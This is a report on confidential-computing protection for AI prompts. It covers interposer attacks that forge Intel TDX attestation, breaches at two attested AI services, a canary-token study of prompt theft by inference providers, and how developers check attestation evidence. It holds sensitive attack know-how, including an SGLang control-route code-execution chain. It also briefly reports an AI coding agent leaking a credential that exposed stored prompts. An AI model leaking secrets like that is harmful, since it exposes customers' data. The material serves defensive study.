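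Protecting Intel's certification key better would not solve the whole problem. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential. They extracted one node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to get the master key that all the network's validators share. dstack's key service, which also keeps a shared root key in a TEE, has a similar weakness.

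### DDRop

Researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop in September 2026. The attack interferes with memory traffic, whereas TEE.fail only reads it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes an interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old encrypted data as if it were new. The attack works against AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX and the server version of Intel SGX.

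The parts for DDRop cost $159 per device when the researchers built ten, excluding labour and research. Later attackers can skip most of the research because the team published the designs and firmware. An attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the computer) and briefly visit the machine once to install the device. The rest of the attack happens in software. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an administrator might notice, but DDRop runs with the memory at full speed.

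On TDX, the researchers used DDRop to take control of the tables that determine which memory a virtual machine can access, and showed that this affects attestation in two ways.

In the first attack, an operator waits until the client has checked the report, then uses DDRop to turn on debugging in the running virtual machine, copy its memory in plaintext and restore the original setting. This bypasses the check in the first section's example, where the client refused a machine whose report showed that debugging was allowed. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on, so an attacker would rarely need more than a few. The attestation status doesn't change. The attack works only in TDX's default mode, and the optional integrity mode prevents it.

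The second attack works in both modes. The attacker starts a virtual machine with their own software and overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved release. When the virtual machine requests a report, TDX produces a valid one containing the false measurement. The attacker has not stolen a key, and the report comes from a genuine Intel machine with current firmware. Checking the registers that record software loaded later would not reliably expose the substitution, because the attacker's software could add the hashes of approved components without running them.

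*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

### The replies from Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD do not dispute that TEE.fail works. Both say it is outside what their products are meant to prevent.

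Intel (2025) set out its position that October in response to WireTap and Battering RAM, two earlier attacks on older DDR4 memory. It said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data, so it planned no CVE, the standard public entry for a security flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published the day the attack became public, confirmed that the position was unchanged for newer processors with DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise says that AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

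A firmware update would not help much. Chuang and colleagues write that, according to Intel, firmware updates cannot change the memory encryption engine in existing processors. These processors will therefore remain vulnerable.

In December 2025, AMD made an exception and released firmware updates for a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* calls this flaw out of scope too, but describes the updates as an additional layer of defence.

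The DDRop researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. Intel had already declared this type of attack out of scope a year earlier, in an October 2025 statement about a possible attack, reported by the security company Fortanix, that uses an interposer to replay data. The statement also suggests the optional integrity mode as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but DDRop's forged measurement shows that this protection is limited.

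### How much physical access matters

The argument for the manufacturers' position is that outsiders can hardly get near these machines. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres, which have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security. An attacker would have to get the equipment past all of this, install it on a running server and retrieve the data, probably with several people knowing. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to vouch for their own TEE machines, also argues that guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install an interposer on the machine.

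But the guards work for the operator, and Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues summarise the manufacturers' position as "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud", although many customers adopted TEEs to avoid having to trust it. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians and contractors among the people who could install DDRop. Someone could also plant a device while a server is being shipped, or a government could compel the operator to give it access.

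Both sides have a point, but they have different attackers in mind. A guarded data centre makes it much harder for a thief to tamper with the clinic's server. It also helps against a single dishonest technician, who has to avoid colleagues and cameras. It does little against a company that decides to read its customers' prompts or is ordered to by a court.

The data centre's guards also cannot stop an outsider from buying an Intel machine, extracting its key at home and forging reports. The outsider would still have to divert the clinic's client to receive any prompts. The risk is greater in networks that accept any machine with a valid report. According to the Ritual essay, every blockchain network that responded publicly to the attacks either already had other controls on who could join or added them afterwards.

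*Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that uses only software. A malicious hypervisor can prevent the chip from setting up its memory protection correctly, then read a virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. An administrator can carry out this attack remotely, without the physical access that an interposer requires.

### Proving where a machine is and who guards it

If security depends on the building that houses the machine, the client needs evidence that the machine is there. A normal TDX quote doesn't provide this. For example, the Ritual essay notes that Google publishes its firmware, so anyone can run it on a TDX machine at home and get a quote that looks like one from Google's cloud.

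The simplest remedy is a list of approved chips. Each Intel quote identifies the processor that produced it, and Intel suggests that owners identify the platform certificates of the machines they control. Customers can then reject quotes from any unlisted server, which makes a key extracted from one useless. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in Private Cloud Compute has a similar purpose. Someone still has to compile the list, and customers have to trust that the listed machines are well guarded.

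Intel has also specified a standard way for operators to make this claim, called Platform Ownership Endorsement. The operator signs a statement that it controls the machine with a particular identifier. A factory reset changes the identifier and invalidates earlier endorsements, which would help an operator recover after a key theft. When the Ritual essay appeared, Intel had not yet released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

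Proof of Cloud, an alliance that includes several blockchain projects, uses site visits to confirm that a specific machine is under a specific provider's control. This doesn't depend on the operator's signature alone, but someone has to check every processor, and a single visit can't prevent tampering the next day. The alliance plans two further levels. One would use a virtual TPM to connect the hardware's identity to the running system, a method from the research paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The other would add continuous monitoring. Neither was in use when the essay appeared.

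The essay compares these with the evidence that Microsoft and Amazon already supply:

| Evidence | Who vouches for the machine | What the customer has to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List of approved chips | Whoever compiles the list | That the list is accurate and the machines are guarded |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The operator | The operator's statement and its physical security |
| Azure's virtual TPM certificate | Microsoft | Microsoft's data centres and the Microsoft software beneath the customer's system |
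| Amazon's Nitro attestation | Amazon | Amazon for both the location and the isolation, since Nitro lacks TEE memory encryption |
| Proof of Cloud, first level | Human witnesses | The witnesses, and everyone with access after their visit |

Google had no equivalent signature for its TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the essay appeared, though one was reportedly in development. Google's virtual TPM, which dstack uses, is a partial substitute but has the weakness described in the previous section.

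In every row of the table, the customer trusts a person or company that the hardware was supposed to remove the need to trust. One reader of the essay asked whether it concluded that TEEs don't work and people should trust the big cloud companies. The author replied that the operator's endorsement closes a specific gap, the case where an attacker has the machine, but conceded that governments with power over the operator remain a threat.

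An endorsement's value to the clinic company depends on who owns the data centre. If the AI provider rents machines from a separate cloud company, the provider's staff cannot open the servers, so the two companies would have to cooperate to read the prompts. The cloud company's statement is then useful evidence that the provider has not tampered with the servers. If the provider owns the data centre, the statement comes from the company that the clinic is trying to check. None of these proofs would detect an interposer that the operator's own technician installed on a listed machine.

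### What the client can check

The client can and should require current firmware, because many flaws in TEEs are in software that manufacturers can repair. For example, a 2026 Intel advisory covers an authentication flaw in the TDX module, the firmware that manages protected virtual machines. Intel rated its severity 7.0 out of 10 and released an update. But the client can't require an update that hasn't been released. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were still pending or unavailable.

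The client can also restrict which chips it accepts, if it has a trustworthy list of them. For the flaw that AMD repaired in December 2025, the client can check the attestation report for a setting associated with the fix.

A client checking an attestation report cannot tell whether someone has stolen the signing key. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Because the processors also use the firmware version to derive the key, someone with the secret could calculate the key for a newer version and sign a report that falsely lists that version. The client's firmware check would then pass on a machine that had never installed the update.

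Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign any value the client expects, so tying the report to the TLS connection does not prevent forgery. It does stop relay attacks, which don't require breaking the genuine machine's hardware. Intel or AMD can revoke the stolen key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft, and nothing in the forged reports shows that the key was stolen.

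## Two breaches of attested AI services: Phala and NEAR AI, November 2026

Phala and NEAR AI, two companies that sell attested AI services, reported breaches in November 2026. Neither attacker needed an interposer or a stolen signing key. The news about Phala followed a wider study of what happens to prompts after they reach AI providers.

The security company Dragos ran the study from July to November, and Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. His team sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing secrets that existed nowhere else, a kind of bait that security researchers call canary tokens. Cornelißen (2026), in the German news article *Dragos*, lists the secrets as AWS keys, hostnames, web addresses and passwords. The keys belonged to an empty account, so nobody had a legitimate reason to try them, and the team could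 trace each attempt to a single prompt.

A login with a planted key is good evidence that someone copied the prompt. A visit to a planted link is weaker evidence, because an automatic scanner may have opened it without anyone reading the rest of the prompt. Even if nobody uses the planted secrets, someone may still have copied the prompt, since a thief looking for patient records has no reason to try an AWS key.

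### What the canaries revealed

Attackers had broken into at least three providers, the first of them in mid-July. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the team sent one provider a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October, each key in its own request. The attacker stole every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before a model ran. This suggests that the attacker was copying traffic where it first arrived, before it reached the model. Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers also copied real customers' prompts.

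Some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, which gives no protection against an intruder who copies prompts as they arrive.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace that offers models from many sellers, some of the cheapest sellers, who appeared to be individuals on home internet connections, turned on request logging and collected the prompts. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. The same person also tested a key that had passed through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, points out that every company in such a chain can read the whole prompt.

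A Chinese AI laboratory that Dragos did not name opened the links planted in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", the share was about two thirds. In another case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team had sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person must have had access to a stored copy.

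### OpenRouter's removals and the providers' replies

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to many providers through a single interface. On 22 November, it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's access point for one model, so a single provider can account for many of them. OpenRouter removed some endpoints only as a precaution, so 125 is not the number of broken promises. It will require validation before restoring any of them and is adapting the canary method for its own regular tests.

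By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the English version of the same news summary. Miller, citing a post on X, writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Dragos did not name the three breached providers either, and they may not be the same three as OpenRouter's.

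The providers that replied publicly gave different explanations. Together AI had stored samples of prompts from June and July. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an AI coding agent put one of the company's credentials in a public repository, and that an outsider used the credential to download the samples and then tested secrets found in them.

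MiniMax, which develops models that other companies resell, said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests OpenRouter had listed as ZDR, and had automatically opened some of those addresses. MiniMax turned the monitoring off on the affected routes, deleted the addresses from its logs and found no other disclosure in the requests it checked. Atlas Cloud, one of its resellers, advised customers to treat any secrets they had sent to three MiniMax models as leaked.

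Developers can restrict their OpenRouter requests to ZDR endpoints, but this still relies on providers' promises. Attestation should protect against most of these leaks. If a client encrypts its prompt to a key that only an attested machine holds, resellers along the way cannot read it, and anyone intercepting traffic at the entrance to the provider's network gets only ciphertext. Phala sells this protection, so its apparent removal needs explaining.

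### The Phala breach

Phala runs all its models in TEEs. According to Miller, OpenRouter supplied most of Phala's traffic, about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, until 11 November, and none after that. TEE-based services together handle 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's tokens, so Miller considers them overrepresented among the three removed providers. But one provider out of three is far too small a sample to show that TEE-based services are less safe than others.

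According to Miller's account, which draws on Phala's own incident report, the attacker got into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protection of the TEE. That alone should not have exposed any prompts, but the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, which should be off when a server receives real customers' prompts. Miller concludes that the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

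With the protection bypassed, an intruder on the server could presumably read any prompts and answers that passed through it. How much the attacker took is less clear. Dragos gave figures, such as the couple of hundred stolen keys, but didn't say which provider they came from, so they may not apply to Phala.

Phala had received earlier warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported similar problems, in which production traffic passed through software left in development bypass mode. After the separate attack on startup scripts in June, the company had advised affected customers to replace their machines and change their secrets, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026).

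### What a client would have seen at Phala

"Developer bypass mode" could describe several arrangements, and a client that checked the evidence would have seen something different in each:

| What the bypass might have done | What the client would have received | Whether a strict client would have refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the server outside a TEE | No valid report for the server's key | Yes |
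| Change the measured software or its manifest | A valid report with a different measurement | Yes, unless the client's list included that measurement |
| Change a setting that the measurement does not cover | A valid report with the approved measurement | No |
| Let an attested gateway send prompts to an unchecked model server | A valid report about the gateway | Only if the client also required evidence about the model server |

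The third arrangement is possible in dstack, whose measurement leaves out the values of environment variables. An engineer could switch on a bypass by changing a variable from "false" to "true". The client can detect this only if the program reports the setting in its evidence. A safer design would leave the bypass out of the production version, so turning it on would require different software with a different hash.

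The fourth arrangement concerns what the gateway does when it cannot verify the server behind it. Phala's *Compliance and open source* advises customers to audit whether the gateway fails closed when they require verification, meaning that it refuses to send the prompt if it cannot verify the server. A customer who doesn't require verification may get an answer from an unverified server.

Most of the developers whose prompts reached Phala could not check anything. In an ordinary request through OpenRouter, the developer's encrypted connection ends at OpenRouter, which opens another one to the provider. OpenRouter was therefore the relying party. If it forwarded prompts without checking Phala's evidence, the TEEs gave those developers no more assurance than a ZDR clause.

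### The NEAR AI breach

At NEAR AI the TEE was in use, and the attacker got in through the software running inside it. The company uses SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and answers requests. SGLang has control routes, which are web addresses for administrators, and one of them updates the model's weights. Miller reconstructs the attack from NEAR AI's public code:

1. The attacker sent a request from outside. NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives requests before SGLang does, should have blocked it, but a bug let it through to a control route.
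2. SGLang can protect these routes with an administrator's password. NEAR AI had never set one, so SGLang accepted the request.
3. The route for updating weights can turn the data it receives into running code, so the attacker's program started inside the TEE.

The attacker then moved on to other systems. A TEE does not stop a program inside it from connecting to the rest of the company's network. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, lists what the attacker reached:

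| Data | Number affected | Inside a TEE? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests being processed on one inference server, including those in confidential mode | Not stated | Yes, for confidential mode |
| Names and email addresses from Private Chat, a discontinued product, with plan and balance details for some accounts | About 100 users | Not stated |
| Chat history, settings and logs of AI agents on an older system | 18 agents | No |
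| API keys that appeared in logs | 2 customers | Not stated |

For the first row, NEAR AI says only that the attacker could have observed the requests. It found no sign that the attacker had opened uploaded files or stored Private Chat conversations. The only conversation data it confirms the attacker took is the agents' chat history, which attestation had never protected.

NEAR AI says the attacker could have observed requests on 8 November, while Miller places the attack between 6 and 8 November. Both can be right if the attacker began on 6 November and gained access to live requests two days later. But if the malicious code was already running on 6 or 7 November, prompts from those days may also have been exposed, and customers who sent them can't rule this out from NEAR AI's report.

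When The Hacker News published *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) on 10 November, NEAR AI had also not said which versions of SGLang were affected, or whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server. The browser company Brave uses NEAR AI's TEEs to run the model GLM 5.3 Flash for its assistant, Leo, and NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any Leo chats.

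NEAR AI describes the cause as a vulnerability in SGLang, which it reported to the project. In Miller's reconstruction, NEAR AI bears more of the responsibility because it left out the password and wrote the faulty proxy. If Miller is right, other companies that use SGLang can block the same attack by setting a password, without waiting for a new version.

### Teemoon's reviews

An outside company, teemoon, had already found part of the problem. It makes an Android app for NEAR AI and has reviewed every software image NEAR AI has released since July, dozens in all. According to Miller, teemoon noted in its August reviews that SGLang's control routes required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and outside requests.

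Teemoon did not notice that one of the routes could run code, or that the proxy had a bug. Its page about the incident admits that the audits "recorded the open door and missed both steps of the chain". Anyone who didn't know the route could run code would see the missing password as a weakness to fix eventually, and anyone who didn't know about the bug would think the proxy made up for it.

The reviews show a benefit of attested services. Teemoon could examine the software because NEAR AI publishes its code and configuration, and attestation lets a reviewer confirm that the servers run that version. Few customers could do this with an ordinary provider. But the attacker could read the same files, and nobody closed the routes in the two or more months between the first warning and the attack.

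Volunteers do most of this work. Miller writes that zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack is the only professional audit of the software under these services. Miller also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers that software. The dstack audit would not have covered SGLang or NEAR AI's proxy.

A developer who read the September review could have removed the affected images' measurements from the client's list of approved software. The client would then have stopped sending prompts to servers running those images. But if every current image had the same weakness, this would have left the developer with no service to use, and few would have thought that justified on the evidence available in September.

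### Why the report stayed valid

A careful client might have noticed the problem at Phala, depending on how the bypass worked. At NEAR AI, the usual checks would have passed during the attack because the TEE was genuine and had started the approved software.

Suppose a server like NEAR AI's starts at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the hardware records the measurement 9f3a. At 2 p.m. an attacker sends a request that makes the model server run malicious code. At 3 p.m. the clinic software company's client connects and sends a fresh nonce. The hardware signs a new report containing the 3 p.m. nonce and the 9 a.m. measurement. The client correctly concludes that the report is new, but the report contains no information about the 2 p.m. attack.

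The registers that software can extend would not reveal this attack, because the attacker's code arrived as data in a request and SGLang ran it without measuring it. A system that measures every program file before starting it could also miss the attack if the code ran in the memory of a program that had already started.

Restarting the server clears the attacker's code from memory but leaves the vulnerability in place, and the restarted server again reports 9f3a. Even after a fix, clients accept the vulnerable version until developers remove its measurement from their lists.

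If malicious code inside the TEE can read the server's TLS private key, the attacker can also copy the key and use it after the break-in ends to try the relay attack described earlier, without breaking any hardware. NEAR AI replaced its credentials after the breach, which is the right response even when there is no evidence that anyone copied them.

### Continuous attestation

One possible remedy is to keep checking the software while it runs. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work. MITRE, a US research organisation, published the draft for public comment in May with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary.

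The draft divides the evidence into three layers: the hardware and firmware, the software image, and the software's behaviour while it runs. For the third layer, a program inside the TEE collects information about the state of the kernel and the behaviour of other programs, such as records of the files they load. An appraiser compares this with expected values and gives each layer a verdict of pass, alert or fail. A separate component sends the signed verdicts to the organisation that relies on the machine, which can then block traffic or stop the release of keys.

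The appraiser runs inside the TEE or next to it, at a higher privilege level on the same hardware. Spina and colleagues give good reasons for this. A kernel check may involve gigabytes of memory, too much to send out every few minutes, and the raw evidence should not leave the protected machine. But the client cannot recalculate the verdict it gets, so it has to trust the appraiser's code. That code therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base and needs its own reference value.

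At Phala in November, the first two layers would have caught a server running outside a TEE or with the wrong software, but so would an ordinary attestation check. An unmeasured setting would have gone unnoticed unless someone had configured the appraiser to check it. The monitoring dashboard was outside the TEE, so a system that monitors only the TEE would not have covered it.

At NEAR AI, the first two layers would have passed throughout the breach, as would a kernel check if the attacker did not modify the kernel. Detection would have depended on SGLang's behaviour. The attacker's later moves might have been noticed, because a model server rarely needs to contact the system behind a discontinued chat product. An attacker who only read prompts from memory would have been much harder to detect, because SGLang reads the same prompts in normal operation.

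Even a good detector takes time. If the appraiser checks every *T* seconds, the organisation needs *d* seconds to react, and the server handles *r* prompts per second, an attacker who arrives at a random moment can read on average

*r* × (*T* / 2 + *d*)

prompts before the server stops. With ten prompts per second, a check every five minutes and a reaction time of one minute, that is 10 × (150 + 60) = 2,100 prompts. The formula also assumes that the next check notices the attack. The thief in Dragos's largest case took every planted request from a few short periods, and an attacker who works like this inside a TEE could remove the malicious code before the appraiser looks.

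If the appraiser runs on the same operating system as the compromised program, an attacker who gains full control of that system can also make the appraiser report a pass. Spina and colleagues include a "lying publisher problem" among the topics of their draft. Running the appraiser at a higher privilege level makes it harder to tamper with, but it still depends on evidence from the system it is checking.

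The draft also lets operators start with the first layer alone and add the others later. A provider could therefore advertise continuous attestation while repeating only the hardware check, which would have passed every time during the NEAR AI breach. A developer should ask which layers the provider checks, how often, and whether the client stops sending prompts when a check fails.

For NEAR AI, a password on the control routes would have taken less work than continuous attestation and should have stopped the attack before it exposed any prompts. Continuous attestation is more useful against flaws that nobody has found yet. Formal proofs of how software handles data, covered in the section on the audit of six systems, are meant to rule out some of those flaws before the server starts.

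## What developers are asked to check: Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted and Phala's Confidential AI

Cohere and Phala both publish detailed instructions for checking attestation evidence, which show what a developer receives and has to do with it. Cohere, a Canadian company that develops language models for businesses, offers Model Vault Encrypted, which runs models in TEEs. Phala's Confidential AI is a gateway to models that several companies run in TEEs. (It is a product, not the company of the same name in the section on dstack.)

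### Cohere's proxy on the customer's side

Cohere's customers run a small program called the OHTTP proxy between their application and the service. OHTTP (Oblivious HTTP) is a standard for encrypting requests so that machines along the way can forward but not read them. The proxy checks the evidence for the confidential virtual machine's public key, then encrypts the prompt using that key.

According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the evidence answers three questions:

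- Is the hardware genuine? Keys built into the processor and the GPU sign the evidence.
- Is it configured securely? Debugging must be off on both chips, and the GPU must be in confidential mode.
- Is it running the expected code? The measurements cover the firmware, kernel, model server and container policy, and the GPU's firmware and driver.

Who checks the answers depends on the processor. On AMD machines, the proxy is the verifier. It sends a fresh nonce, receives the raw evidence, checks AMD's signature and has NVIDIA's service assess the GPU. It then compares the results with a policy file that lists the accepted measurements. This is the background-check model from the first section.

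On Intel machines, Cohere uses the passport model. Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes. The proxy verifies Intel's signature and checks that the token has not expired, that it is linked to the encryption key, and that the evidence matched an approved policy. The proxy doesn't send a nonce, so the customer relies on Intel to check that the evidence is new.

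The proxy runs these checks automatically. If any check fails, it refuses to connect and the prompt stays on the customer's machine. Customers can also click a green shield in Cohere's web app to see the results, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that nothing ties this display to the customer's own connection. For demonstrations, Cohere offers a proxy that it hosts itself, which puts both the check and the unencrypted prompt on a machine that Cohere controls.

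The proxy checks the measurements against a policy set by Cohere, which also writes the server software. Cohere takes the expected measurements from its own build and publishes them in a public repository called Integritee. Each release is signed and has an entry in a public transparency log, and on AMD machines the proxy installs only releases with a valid signature. Customers can also compare the hash of the policy their proxy used with the hash of the published file.

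These steps make it hard for Cohere to secretly give one customer a different policy, but they don't show that anyone outside Cohere has examined the approved software. Cohere argues that customers don't have to take its word, because they or an independent party can rebuild the open-source code and compare the measurements. The proxy doesn't do this for them. The next section covers how often such rebuilding works.

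### Phala's response, field by field

A Phala customer sends a 32-byte nonce and receives an attestation report about the gateway. Phala's *Attestation*, an earlier version of the instructions, describes these main parts:

- The hardware quote is the signed TDX evidence. Everything else in the response depends on it.
- The key set contains the gateway's public keys for encrypted connections, encrypted prompts and signed receipts.
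- The endorsement is a signature over the key set, made with the gateway's identity key.
- The source provenance names a code repository, a version and, if available, a container image.
- The freshness field records when the gateway produced the report and when it becomes outdated.

Phala's *Attestation report* describes a later format and lists no endorsement. The quote already covers the key set, so a second signature may have added little. The expiry time is now in the key set, so nobody can change it without invalidating the quote.

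To check that the quote covers the keys, the developer recalculates two hashes. If *W* is the key set and *n* the nonce, then

*d* = SHA-256(JCS(*W*)) and *r* = SHA-256(*S*(*d*, *n*)),

where JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that everyone gets the same bytes, and *S* is a fixed text containing *d* and *n*. The first 32 bytes of the quote's data field must equal *r*, and the other 32 must be zero. An extra space or a different field order changes the hash, so a formatting mistake looks the same as an attack. Phala warns that sorting the fields with jq, a common command-line tool, does not reliably produce the JCS format.

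The developer then uses the log of loaded components to recalculate the TDX register RTMR3 and confirms that the logged hash of the application's manifest matches the manifest in the response. This shows which configuration the gateway started with.

Phala used to tell developers to check the source provenance by comparing the repository and version with a release they trusted. It now tells them to compare the measured manifest hash with a list of approved releases that they obtained independently. It calls the provenance fields "inspection labels" because the gateway's software supplies them, so malicious software could list a harmless repository. In Phala's example, the field for the image's hash is empty.

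The report covers only the gateway, where prompts are in plaintext. To check the server that runs the model, the developer has to read the signed receipt that comes with each answer. The receipt contains hashes of the exact request and response and refers to a session record with the evidence about the model server. Phala marks each claim in that record as asserted, refuted or unknown. The gateway can accept a server with outdated firmware and record the claim that its firmware is current as refuted, leaving the developer to decide whether that matters. For some providers, even an asserted GPU claim does not prove that the GPU is attached to the attested processor.

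A receipt arrives after the developer has sent the prompt, so the developer can use it to reject an answer but not to take back the patient notes. Phala writes that the gateway refuses to forward a prompt unless it has verified the model server. If the gateway's software does this, the notes never reach an unverified model server.

### Calculations and judgements

Some of these checks are calculations with one correct answer. Others require deciding what is acceptable, and two careful customers could decide differently.

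| What the evidence states | Kind of check | What to compare it with | Where that value comes from | Can a developer do it alone? | What can go wrong if skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A genuine chip signed this | Calculation | Certificate chain and revocation lists | Intel or AMD | Yes, with an open-source verifier | Forged evidence passes |
| This answers your nonce | Calculation | The number just sent | The client | Yes, but Intel does it on Cohere's Intel machines | An old report passes |
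| These keys belong to the attested machine | Calculation | Recalculated hashes and the key of the live connection | The response and the connection | Yes, but not in a web browser | The prompt goes to another machine |
| This configuration started | Calculation | Register recalculated from the log | The quote and the log | Yes, with suitable software | The provider shows one configuration and runs another |
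| The GPU runs genuine firmware | Calculation | Reference values | NVIDIA | Only with data from NVIDIA | Altered GPU firmware passes |
| The keys expire at this time | Calculation, then judgement | The current time and a maximum lifetime | The client's clock and the developer's policy | Yes | The client keeps trusting old keys |
| This release is running | Judgement | A list of approved releases | A reviewer or the provider | Rarely | Any software in a real TEE passes |
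| This operating-system image started | Judgement | A list of production images | The image's developers | Only with their list | The operator may be able to log in |
| The firmware has this status | Judgement | Security advisories and a minimum version | The manufacturer and the developer's policy | Partly; weighing an advisory takes expertise | A machine with known flaws passes |
| The software comes from this repository | Judgement | The measured release | The running software itself | Only by rebuilding it | Little, if the release has been checked |
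| The gateway verified the model server | Judgement | Evidence in the session record | The gateway and the server's operator | Partly | The developer knows only about the gateway |

A service can pass all the calculations and still give its operator access. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests providers every day, found that in May 2026 models which Phala hosted behind the RedPill gateway were running a development version of the operating system. At each start, a script copied the operator's key into the system, which allowed the operator to log in with full control. The script was part of the measurement, so the attestation recorded it correctly. To see the problem, a developer had to know what the operating system image and the script did.

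Phala's instructions are inconsistent about whether its current software detects development operating systems. *TypeScript ACI Verifier* describes a setting that rejects development and unknown operating systems, but Phala's page on the manual procedure states that the same software does not distinguish production images from development ones. Both recommend a separate dstack verifier, which is the safer choice until Phala resolves the contradiction.

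Developers also have to judge whether outdated firmware is acceptable. On Intel machines, Cohere shows it as a warning rather than a failure, because the answer depends on which security advisories apply. A developer at the clinic software company would have to read Intel's advisories and decide whether a flaw in memory isolation matters for patient notes, which most application developers have no training to do.

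### What user studies have tested

No published study appears to have observed developers reading attestation evidence from an AI service, so nobody knows how often they get these checks wrong. The closest is *Usability and Security of Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Library APIs* (Rao, Limonta and Lindqvist, 2022), which concerns the security chips from the section on dstack. In that study, nine developers with TPM experience worked on several tasks, including verifying a signed TPM quote.

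The command for this prints no message when it succeeds. One participant ran it once with the correct files and once with false ones to see whether the result differed. Another, who had never worked with attestation, read the manual page and concluded that verifying a quote meant checking its signature. Verification also requires checking that the signing key came from a genuine TPM and could sign only the TPM's own data. Seven of the nine participants had trouble interpreting the output of the commands they used.

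Nine people are too few to estimate an error rate, and Cohere's proxy hides most of these steps. The second participant's mistake is still relevant because Phala's customers can make a similar one by accepting a valid quote without checking it against a list of approved releases.

Other research on TEEs covers different people or tasks. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (2025) examined the code of 241 open-source TEE projects and found that 32.4% had written their own cryptographic functions instead of using the official ones available. *They don't care about this* (2026) interviewed 12 maintainers of TEE software rather than customers who check it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) surveyed more than 800 non-experts, who felt more comfortable sharing data when a system was more open to review. One extra minute of explanation at least halved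 their rate of misconceptions. The participants did not verify anything, however, and their comfort is not evidence that a system is secure.

### By hand, with a library or through a service

A developer can do the checks by hand. Phala's *Verify a Response* provides commands for downloading the evidence, but warns that they only display it. The earlier instructions offered a service for verifying the quote, but it ran on Phala's own servers, so developers who used it relied on Phala to validate its own evidence. Developers who run a verifier locally avoid this, but they still have to trust the chip manufacturers and whoever supplied the list of approved software. This approach takes a lot of work because somebody has to review every new release.

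Most developers will use the provider's library instead. Phala's library for Node.js and Bun, two systems for running JavaScript on servers, obtains a fresh report before the first prompt and accepts only connections that use an attested key. It cannot do this in a web browser, because browser code can't access the server's certificate. The developer also has to call a separate function to check each receipt. An ordinary OpenAI or Anthropic library pointed at Phala's address works normally but verifies nothing on the customer's side.

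If the clinic software company installs Phala's library without a list of approved releases, the library accepts any software in a genuine TDX machine. A developer might later fill the empty list with the hash from that day's report. The library would then reject any other release, but if that day's release logs prompts, the company would have approved it. Phala tells developers never to copy a hash this way. They need a hash from someone who has reviewed the release, because the library cannot review it.

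Using a provider's library means trusting the provider's code again. This is better than accepting the provider's verdict, because the code runs on the customer's machine, where the customer can keep one version and have it reviewed. But the code can still contain mistakes. *Is private inference real yet?* reported in May that another Phala program, private-ai-verifier, read tokens from NVIDIA and Intel without checking their signatures, so anyone able to substitute a token could have forged a favourable result. The registry's own tests used this program and had the same weakness.

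The remaining option is an outside verifier, which on Cohere's Intel machines is Intel Trust Authority. This service is independent of Cohere, but Intel also made the processor. Intel offers customers proof that the service ran unmodified code in SGX enclaves. That proof would help against a dishonest employee who runs the service, but customers would still have to trust Intel, which designed SGX and certifies the keys that sign the proof.

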